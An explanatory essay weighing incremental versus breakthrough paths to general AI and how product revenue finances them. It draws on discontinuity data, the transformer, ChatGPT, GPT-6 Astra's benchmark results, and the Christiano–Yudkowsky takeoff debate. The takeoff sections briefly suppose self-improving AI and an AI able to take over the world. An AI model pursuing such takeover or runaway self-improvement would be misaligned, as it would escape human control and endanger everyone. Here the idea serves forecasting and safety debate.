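# Incremental and breakthrough paths to general AI, and how commercial revenue pays for them

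## What is in dispute: general AI, increments and breakthroughs

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people can. Researchers who expect it disagree about how it will arrive. Some expect it to come from a long series of increments, meaning improvements that continue existing methods and keep performance roughly on its earlier trend. Others think it depends on a breakthrough that is still missing, meaning a new idea or method without which general AI would arrive much later or never. The answer matters for funding because a company can sell increments along the way and use the proceeds to develop more, but it can't sell a discovery it hasn't finished.

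The two camps often misunderstand each other because "AGI" has no agreed threshold and people use "breakthrough" for at least four different things. One person can cite an event as proof of a sudden leap while another counts it as steady progress, and both can have their facts right.

### How models improve

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set these numbers, developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm compares them with the real text and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The average error, which researchers call the loss, falls over trillions of tokens, and the network learns grammar, facts and a good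 deal of reasoning. The developers then train it further on sample answers written by people, human ratings of rival answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

All this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. For the first stage of training there is a common rule of thumb, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also uses:

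C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or better methods. Improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, and it gives the same performance for less compute or more performance for the same compute. Researchers express the benefit of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. If the method needs only half the operations to reach the same loss, its gain is 2. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from an earlier estimate that training methods for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They argue that a method's gain need not be fixed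 and may grow with the amount of compute the developer has available.

### A goal without a finishing line

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialised chips, in its largest training run up to then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company did not officially call the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

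Whether a system counts as general AI depends on the definition. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports the launch alongside OpenAI's own definition, which is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. Nearly every word of that is open to interpretation. "Most" might mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wages, and "highly autonomous" could allow a little human checking or a lot.

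ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This standard is about learning, and the words "any skill" make it very strict. The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The foundation called this a "step-function change" but declined to call the model AGI, saying that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. When it launched the test, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

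Someone could accept every one of these measurements and side with either Brockman or ARC Prize. If "AGI" is a label that people attach at some point as abilities improve, its arrival will look like an event however smooth the improvement is, because the number of AGI systems has to go from zero to one on some particular day. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, makes the same point about a brand of scooter in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The day the first Xootr scooter left the factory counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of Xootr scooters. AI Impacts treats such cases separately, which is sensible because the date when the label "AGI" becomes appropriate tells us very little about whether the abilities behind it came suddenly.

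### Four questions inside one word

People who call an advance a breakthrough may mean that a large new idea lay behind it, that some measured ability jumped above its earlier trend, or that its effects on the world came all at once. Quite often they mean only that progress has been very fast. Settling one of these four claims does not settle the others.

How big an idea was depends on what would have happened without it. It was a small idea, however clever it looked, if a dozen other teams would have found it within months, or if the old method would have reached the same result soon enough with more compute. No chart can settle this directly, because nobody observed what would have happened otherwise.

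A new model can look like a leap or a small step depending on which test is cited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at the computer, but only from 60.9 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several tests.

AI's effects on the world, such as users, sales, jobs and headlines, depend on price, convenience and luck as well as ability. In computer chess, for example, people remember 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Deep Blue was a specially built machine, and the ratings of ordinary chess programs show nothing unusual that year.

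Fast progress is easily confused with sudden progress. If some measure of ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years. The last year alone adds 512, more than all the earlier years together, and the measure grows eightfold every three years. This growth is very fast but still continuous, because anyone who knew the doubling time could have predicted every value. AI that improves AI might produce even steeper growth. AI Impacts notes that this too would strictly not be a discontinuity if each step were only a little faster than the last, although it could feel much like one to people at the time.

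In practice, progress is continuous if a slightly worse system exists slightly before each new one. Two people may agree that AI will transform the economy within five years and disagree completely about whether progress will be continuous. A field can also progress slowly for decades and then jump.

### Measuring a jump

To make "sudden" mean something, one needs a trend to compare against. AI Impacts measures a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, in years of normal progress:

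jump in years = (new value − value expected on trend) ÷ normal progress per year

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, so it would be at 610 today on that trend. A new invention takes it to 800, a jump of 190 units above the trend, which equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

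Computer chess is a real but more modest case. For decades the Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a wider gap in points means that the stronger player wins more often. The best program had 1,631 points at the end of 1984 and 2,935 at the end of 2007, a gain of about 57 points a year. At the end of 2008 the leader had 3,238, about 246 points above the roughly 2,992 expected from the trend. That jump equals 4.3 years of progress at the earlier rate.

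AI Impacts has published two figures for this leap. Its page on the likelihood of discontinuities gives a bit over five years and dates the leap to 2007, whereas *Historic trends in chess AI* gives four years and dates it to 2008. The full rise of 303 points equals 5.3 years of normal progress, but the formula counts only progress above the trend, so subtracting the year that had passed leaves about four. The dates presumably differ because the leap falls between two year-end entries.

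A change in test conditions produced perhaps half of the leap. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead in 2008, just as the association moved some of its testing to a much faster computer. The average program on the list gained about 120 points around then. Subtracting those points as the effect of the new computer leaves Deep Rybka 3 with about 180 points, or a little over two years above trend.

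Even the full figure is minor by AI Impacts' standards. The group calls a jump "substantial" only if it equals at least ten years of progress, and "large" only if it equals at least a century. Ten events met the standard for "large" in its survey of 37 technological trends, *Discontinuous progress in history*.

The formula's weakness is that someone has to decide whether past progress was linear or exponential, and when it began. This choice hardly matters with 23 years of chess ratings, but it can determine the answer for a new AI benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, followed by Astra. A straight line through the earliest scores would make Astra's result a jump of many years. An exponential through the later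 ones might make it no jump at all, and a handful of scores from a few months is too little data to choose between the two.

Astra's score is also unclear. The figures that spread after the launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, but the two models had taken the test under different conditions, as The Next Web explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and under it Astra scored 62.7%. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. That change alone raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the "low" setting. The like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous, but the rest of the headline gain came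 from a change in the test conditions, as did the extra points in the 2008 chess ratings.

### A large idea that took years: the transformer

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Earlier language models mostly used a design called the LSTM, which processes a passage one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer lets each word draw directly on every earlier word, and it can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

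The transformer is the usual candidate for a single breakthrough idea in recent AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fits a statistical model to the published results of many systems, then compares the predicted loss for transformers with that for other designs of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. It estimates a gain of 7.2, with a wide margin of error (3.3 to 45.7). That is about a fifth of all the gains from better methods over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. By this estimate, the transformer, which took over the whole field, brought fewer years of progress than one new chess program together with one new test computer.

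Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so the gain from using it depends on scale. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a better level. Extending the curves, they estimated a gain of about 77 times for the training budgets of 2017 and about 352 times for those of 2023. These larger figures are uncertain because they are long extrapolations from tiny models. Still, the experiments compare the two designs directly, which the statistical estimate could not do. Replacing 7 with 77 in the earlier calculation makes the transformer worth about four years of algorithmic progress when it was introduced.

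The finding also helps to explain why so little seemed to happen in 2017. Much of the transformer's advantage emerged only as training budgets grew, which they did about fourfold a year for notable models. GPT-3, which OpenAI later developed into the basis of ChatGPT, appeared in 2020, and the public took notice only at the end of 2022. The transformer was therefore a large idea whose effects came gradually. Whether it meets the definition of a breakthrough depends on whether a delay of two to four years counts as "much later". The estimates probably make the LSTM look better than it was, since they count arithmetic operations and leave out how badly word-by-word reading suits modern chips.

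### A sudden effect from a small change: ChatGPT

ChatGPT is close to the reverse case. OpenAI released it in late November 2022 as a free research preview. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported a UBS study that estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

OpenAI (2022) said it built ChatGPT from an existing GPT-3.5 model, which had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings and used it to train the chatbot to give answers that would rank highly. OpenAI had already used these methods for InstructGPT, which it had released in January 2022 without pitching it to the public.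 ChatGPT's training differed mainly in the conversational data.

The people who built ChatGPT were as surprised as anyone. Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Jan Leike told him that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially either. The difference was that anyone could open a web page and talk to it.

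The technical change may have been somewhat larger than this suggests. Liam Fedus, another of the builders, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect, and Schulman found the new model better at inferring what users wanted. Perhaps the model had gained a real ability that mattered to ordinary people but that the benchmarks of 2022 did not measure. Even with a generous allowance for this, the technical change was modest compared with the public response of 100 million users in two months. Public reaction is a poor guide to technical progress, and anyone who dates the progress of AI by its famous launches will see far more jumps than there were.

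### Ideas against capability

Almost any kind of advance can be fast or affect the world, so it helps to sort advances instead by the size of the idea and by how measured capability changes.

| | Sudden capability: a jump above trend | Gradual capability: close to trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Large idea** | The first atomic bomb; a single missing algorithm for general intelligence, if there is one | The transformer, whose advantage grew with compute |
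| **Small idea** | Computer chess in 2008 (a jump of about four years); Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score after a change of harness | Refinements to the transformer since 2017, most of them worth less than a twofold gain; ChatGPT |

People who expect general AI to come by increments mostly have the bottom right cell in mind, and people who expect a decisive discovery have the top left. The transformer fits neither cell, but both sides cite it as support. Those who expect a discovery argue that modern AI rests on one great invention and may well need another. Those who expect increments answer that, measured on the progress curves, the transformer was worth a few years of ordinary progress, and that there was something useful to build at every stage.

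## The argument that general AI will come by steady accumulation

The case for increments draws on the history of technology and on what happens once there is money to be made. No one person is responsible for all of it, but it comes down to four premises:

1. In most fields, progress comes more from many small innovations than from a few large ones, and AI resembles other fields.
2. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology.
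3. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable.
4. Where such intermediate systems are valuable, investors and companies compete to improve them, which leaves few large gains for a latecomer to find.

If all this is right, general AI should arrive as the latest in a long series of products, each somewhat better than the one before. The argument allows for large ideas such as the transformer, whose benefits still came gradually, but it implies that a single discovery is unlikely to take AI from commercially useless to general.

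### Lumpiness and the debate of 2008

Lumpiness is the degree to which a field's total progress comes from a few large innovations. Suppose ten years of research make some process 1,000 times cheaper. If that gain came from a hundred improvements of about 7% each, a team that kept one of them secret would have hardly any lead. But if one invention made the process 500 times cheaper and everything else only halved the cost again, the invention's owner would be almost impossible to catch.

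Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, centres his case against a sudden arrival of AI on lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. In late 2008 he debated the question at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI able to improve its own design, which could then outstrip the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that tools which help to make better tools are nothing new, because the whole economy consists of them. He argued that teams copy, buy and sell one another's improvements, so a leading team tends to lose its advantage. He also thought that intelligence depends more on a large store of accumulated knowledge than on a clever design.

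Hanson's example was an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims that its tools for improving tools will soon let it outgrow the world economy. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly in the hope that its inventions would speed up its later work. The inventions were excellent, but they spread over decades, mostly through other people's companies, and the laboratory never grew rapidly.

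Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes. His argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on uploads, though, and he has also supported it with data on academic citations. In every discipline a few papers receive a large share of the citations, and the distributions look much the same after adjusting for each field's average. If citations track the size of innovations, anyone who thinks AI is unusually lumpy needs to explain why.

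The citation result is weaker than it sounds, because citations measure attention and credit as well as usefulness, and because fields could all be equally lumpy and still be quite lumpy. The transformer offers a more direct check. It supplied between a fifth and rather more than two-fifths of nine years' progress in methods, based on two estimates of its initial gain, 7 and 77 times. That is a lot for one idea, though its share falls to between a tenth and a fifth when growth in training compute is also counted. So no single idea produced most of the progress, but the ideas were not all small.

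Yudkowsky thinks events have gone against Hanson. He returned to their dispute in a long online exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who took the gradualist side (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky's evidence included AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, with which Google's DeepMind laboratory mastered the game of Go and the prediction of protein shapes, and the language model GPT-3. Of these, GPT-3 is probably the strongest evidence against Hanson, who, according to Yudkowsky, expected AI skills to stay specific to their domains. But GPT-3's breadth doesn't show that progress is lumpy, because one network can cover hundreds of subjects and still improve a little at a time.

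### How rare large jumps have been

The best historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a survey of past technologies that covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. The trends include the height of buildings, the span of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials superconduct.

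AI Impacts (2019) did not choose these trends at random. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people privately, offering a bounty, and searching online images for abrupt-looking graphs. They left about fifty unexamined or unfinished. For the trends they did pursue, they measured the jumps and then judged whether each one clearly broke with the earlier pattern. This step matters because a point can easily land a century "ahead" of a trend based on a few unreliable data points.

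They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, including 39 equal to at least a century. Only 14 of those 39 were clear breaks. Ten events produced these 14, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and the first atomic bombs. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one clear break.

Large, clear jumps were rare in any given year, with about a 0.1% annual chance in an average trend, but they supplied 14% of all the progress in such a trend. The second figure seems more relevant to general AI, since the question is how AI will cover the remaining distance to a particular level of ability, not whether a large jump will happen next year. Katja Grace, who wrote up the results for AI Impacts, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common.

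The true figure for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers searched for jumps. AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound. There is also some error in the other direction, because the group studied certain trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those years. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, contained no jumps of ten years or more.

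Another pattern in the data gives gradualists less support. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump often marks the start of faster progress, so people who have just seen one should not expect progress to return to its earlier rate.

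Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology that did advance in a sudden leap. Explosives are rated by the weight of TNT needed to match the effect of one kilogram of them. Over roughly a thousand years, the best rating rose from about 0.5 to 2, doubling twice, or once every 500 years. The bombs of 1945 had a rating of about 4,500. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years at the old pace. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and over 3,000 years if the trend is drawn in other ways.

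The cost of explosive power did not jump in the same way. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, whereas TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, spread over the nine bombs built by 1946, raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb. Nuclear weapons compare better when measured by cost per death. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs were about as cost-effective as firebombing, even with development included, and that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, nuclear bombs were ten times cheaper. Measured by cost, then, the arrival of nuclear weapons looks more like several years of very fast improvement than a single jump.

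One could accept every number in the survey and still argue that AI fits poorly with the other cases. For example, software is easy to copy, so the first general AI could become a million almost at once. AI Impacts replies that nearly all software has this property. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines overnight, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying would multiply an existing jump, but can't easily create one. This seems right, provided that general AI also has a slightly worse predecessor.

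### Why a slightly worse system should come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) explains why he expects such a predecessor. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. When Christiano and Yudkowsky had their exchange, the world economy was growing by 3% or 4% a year, a rate at which doubling takes about twenty years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be an upheaval, with AI having large effects before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

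The argument starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would still be worth an enormous amount. In Christiano's example, a project can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that money would have been enough to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Someone would surely have done so, because it would have earned them six months of huge profits.

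Yudkowsky grants that there are always precursors but denies that they must be nearly as useful as what follows them. He knows of no earlier cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower than it did. Chimpanzees have most of the biology behind human intelligence but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for economic usefulness, a point that *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* also treats as the heart of his position. AI developers do select for it, he argues, and if general reasoning is useful they will try to get some of it into their products as early as possible, even if that means sacrificing speed or spending more money.

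The survey of past technologies contains a good example of value that appears only past a threshold. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, the first non-stop flight crossed the Atlantic at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of a liner in 1909, but early planes could fly only hundreds of feet. Speed and range both improved year by year, but the gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until range reached about 1,600 miles, when years of gains raised the record all at once.

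If most intellectual jobs are like the Atlantic crossing, where a plane that could fly only most of the way was no use, AI might improve smoothly but become valuable suddenly. An assistant that does 95% of a job may be worth little if finding and fixing the other 5% takes as long as doing the whole job. However, the plane that made the crossing was a modified bomber, and governments had paid for bombers because planes with a shorter range were already useful for something else. Similarly, a product that isn't yet good enough for one use can still earn money from others. Anyone who followed the range and speed of aircraft could also have predicted the jump in value.

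Yudkowsky also doubts that even good intermediate systems could have much economic effect. He argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters when approval to sell it takes years. Christiano answers that much of the economy is less restricted than medicine, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that every country is unlikely to refuse to build such things. This disagreement is partly about how to measure AI's impact. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives the example of European empires, which ruled most of the Americas by 1700, although growth in world output picked up only around 1850. A reply on the same page says that Europe's own growth was already extraordinary by then. World output may be a late and imprecise measure of who has gained power, but it is closer to what a company can sell.

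Self-improvement is a harder case, because a feedback process can change its behaviour completely at a threshold while its parts change very little. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron produces some average number of neutrons in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, an average of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while an average of 1.001 leaves about 22,000 for every one. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this sudden change inside a pile has nothing to do with the leap in the power of bombs, although people often confuse the two.

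Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research. He expects it to make the whole field twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again after six months, and again after three. But he thinks the effects will be noticeable before the last few doublings. He argues that if some AI could improve itself beyond recognition in a day, then one from years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off. This argument assumes that the speed of self-improvement rises gradually from slow to fast, and it fails if some missing component holds the process below the critical point until someone adds it.

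By the end of their exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about revenue than one might expect. Christiano's main change of mind was realising that Yudkowsky did not predict that someone would come from nowhere with a hugely profitable model, only that someone might do so with a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky thought the next ten years could well bring self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions, all without general AI. Smoothly rising revenue is therefore weaker evidence for a gradual path than it looks, because it is also consistent with the views of Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of a sudden one.

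### How competition smooths progress

Once an AI system earns money, a better one can earn more, so companies have a reason to look for every improvement that will repay its cost. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, illustrates the consequence with a simple model in which a large number of possible projects all get a little cheaper every year. A project that is a fantastic bargain this year was already a good deal last year, so someone would have done it then. Nothing would therefore become a bargain suddenly, though a new technology could still be suddenly powerful if it was also very expensive.

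In AI, Christiano expects this to hold only at the frontier. A struggling project may improve suddenly when its team learns a training trick it had missed, but the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He explains AlphaGo in the same way. Individual programmers had written much of the earlier Go software, so when a large laboratory with a great deal of compute took up the problem, progress jumped ahead by a few years. A laboratory can't repeat this in a field where its rivals have already spent hundreds of billions.

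Revenue is usually treated as a result of gradual progress, but on this account it also helps keep progress gradual. Christiano guessed in 2021 that Codex, an early coding assistant from OpenAI, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year in value and then double annually. A company relying on such a product could not justify spending $1 billion on a leap, but it could spend a few million on a better version, and perhaps twice as much the year after. It would make each large gain roughly when it could first afford to. Customers would also show the company which weaknesses mattered, so it would put less effort into abilities nobody wanted. In this revenue loop, sales of better models pay for the compute and research behind the next ones.

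The loop smooths progress only while spending grows roughly in step with what the products are worth. Investors, lenders or a parent company can break this link by paying for a much larger project than sales would support. Christiano accepts this, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field went from $100 billion of research in its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. Competition can also weaken the loop. Yudkowsky notes that when several companies sell similar coding tools, they may earn far less than the tools are worth, and their earnings may barely rise as the tools improve.

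Past technologies give the smoothing argument some support. AI Impacts separated product features, such as ship size, from measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features contained 73 of the survey's 88 jumps. The six trends in product performance contained two, neither as large as a century of progress at the earlier rate. This pattern is expected if people improve most steadily the things they most want. However, six trends is a small sample, and the researchers did not directly test whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

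Grace points out that the story behind the model is false for nuclear weapons, although they seem to fit it because they were immensely powerful, immensely expensive and no great bargain. Nobody had looked at the bomb a few years earlier and decided that it was not yet worth the money. Even physicists mostly thought it impossible, and as soon as governments took it seriously, they were willing to spend a significant fraction of national income on it. In a later post, Grace (2015) concludes that people discovered nuclear weapons only after the weapons were already worth building. Until then, competition could not use up the gain from building them, because no competitor knew about it.

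Yudkowsky's main objection to the market argument is that investment in AI could reach a trillion dollars and still miss the approach that leads to general AI. Someone might then put $1 billion into that approach before anyone else had put in $100 million. The approach could be what the investor Peter Thiel calls a "secret", something that people could find out but that few yet believe. All the money spent on better ways to travel did not produce a crowd of rivals building nearly the same machine as the Wright brothers, and billions spent on better software did not produce a second team like AlphaGo's. Yudkowsky allows that general AI might instead come from the work that already attracts the most investment, but says that people who are sure of this should explain how they know.

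Christiano's best reply is that someone would notice the missing approach while it was still weak, because it should be useful for other things too. Companies already use much the same machine-learning methods for many different products, so a technique that improved general problem-solving ought to improve some of those products. Nuclear fission was different, because a little of it was no help to a maker of ordinary explosives. The reply is persuasive if the technique works a bit at small scale, but less so if it does worse than existing methods until someone has spent a great deal on it, since a company with customers to keep may give up on it early.

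### Drexler's services

The discussion so far has assumed that general AI will be a particular system that somebody builds. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler describes AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded job such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. He calls the end point of this growth "comprehensive AI services".

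Developing AI involves separate jobs, such as proposing designs, preparing data, running training and testing the results. AI services can take over these jobs one at a time, so AI can get better at improving AI without any single system rewriting itself. The collection of services becomes general when it can quickly produce a new service for almost any new task. It would then meet a definition of general AI based on doing most intellectual work, even if no single service did, and there might be no particular day when this became true.

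Drexler's picture makes thresholds much less of a problem for gradualists. Even if each of a thousand services were worthless until it reached some standard, their total value would rise fairly smoothly if they reached their standards on different dates. The early services could then help pay for the later ones, and investors would not need to wait for general AI to see a return.

Language models so far support only part of this argument. Companies do sell AI as a service, and they connect models to search engines, calculators and other programs. But a single network now translates, writes code and answers legal questions, so AI is more integrated than a collection of separately developed services would be. Customers may also pay more for one system that handles a whole project than for twenty services they have to coordinate themselves. Developers can still improve a broad model gradually,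 but integration makes the thresholds less independent. If a thousand services all fall short for the same reason, such as an inability to learn from experience on the job, fixing that one fault could move most of them past their thresholds together.

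## The argument that general AI needs a decisive breakthrough

Many researchers think that current AI has a shared fault of this kind, and that nobody yet knows how to fix it. Others expect a breakthrough because they believe intelligence rests on a compact algorithm, and that whoever found it would get far ahead of everyone else. A third group thinks no new idea is needed, but expects that AI will soon take over AI research and that progress will then speed up enormously. People often treat these as one argument, although any of them could be right while the others are wrong. They also have different consequences for a company that hopes to sell products along the way.

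### Something that current methods lack

The simplest version of the argument is that general intelligence requires a particular ability that present methods will not produce however far developers scale them up, so someone has to find a new method. But the people who make this argument disagree about which ability is missing.

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the missing ability is reliable generalisation, which means applying what one has learned to unfamiliar situations. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would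 expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

He offered this to explain an oddity in the models of 2025. They did very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then fix that one by bringing back the first. Developers tend to choose training problems with the tests in mind, so if learning transfers poorly, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

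Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do, because they learn to write software and do algebra from far fewer examples than a model needs. He accepts that evolution explains why people learn to see and move quickly, but our ancestors did not write software or do algebra. He says he has ideas about what this better method is but can't discuss them freely.

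Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field now has to return to research. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. The clarification makes his position harder to test, since steady progress is now compatible with it.

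Sutskever's claim about generalisation is easier to check, and a year later it looks weaker. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described earlier. These games test almost directly how fast a system learns something new. Models therefore no longer learn more slowly than people at every task, though he may still be right about long, messy jobs, because the games are small and closed.

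Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing neural networks, thinks that language models lack a world model. A world model predicts the outcome of a series of actions, he explained in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. A system that has one can try out several plans internally and choose the best. LeCun's full list of what language models lack, in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, also includes lasting memory and the ability to break a plan into smaller plans. He prefers a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, which learns from video. It predicts an abstract summary of the next moment rather than every pixel, because most of the pixels show unpredictable detail such as the movement of leaves.

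LeCun's best-known argument for a breakthrough is about data. He estimated in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, or roughly fifty times the text used to train a large language model at the time. He was still comparing children with chatbots in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). But bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, because most of what the eye sends is repetitive and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason.

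LeCun also argues that the way language models predict is itself at fault. The Decoder reported this from his debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, who defended the current architecture. LeCun's usual explanation is that errors build up. If each word had an independent 1% chance of sending an answer off course, a 100-word answer would stay on course 37% of the time and a 1,000-word answer almost never. This calculation is weak because it assumes independence, while models that reason at length can detect a mistake and go back. If errors simply multiplied, OpenAI's system could not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, after 88 hours of work in 2026.

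LeCun now accepts that language models do well at mathematics and programming, which he attributes to the predictable sequences in those fields. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks, made in Seoul in October 2026, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His remaining evidence is mostly about physical skills. For example, no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. Sutskever thinks evolution gave us a head start on this kind of skill, so driving is weaker evidence of missing methods than coding is. Physical skills also matter less if general AI means doing most intellectual work, unless planning well in general requires physical understanding.

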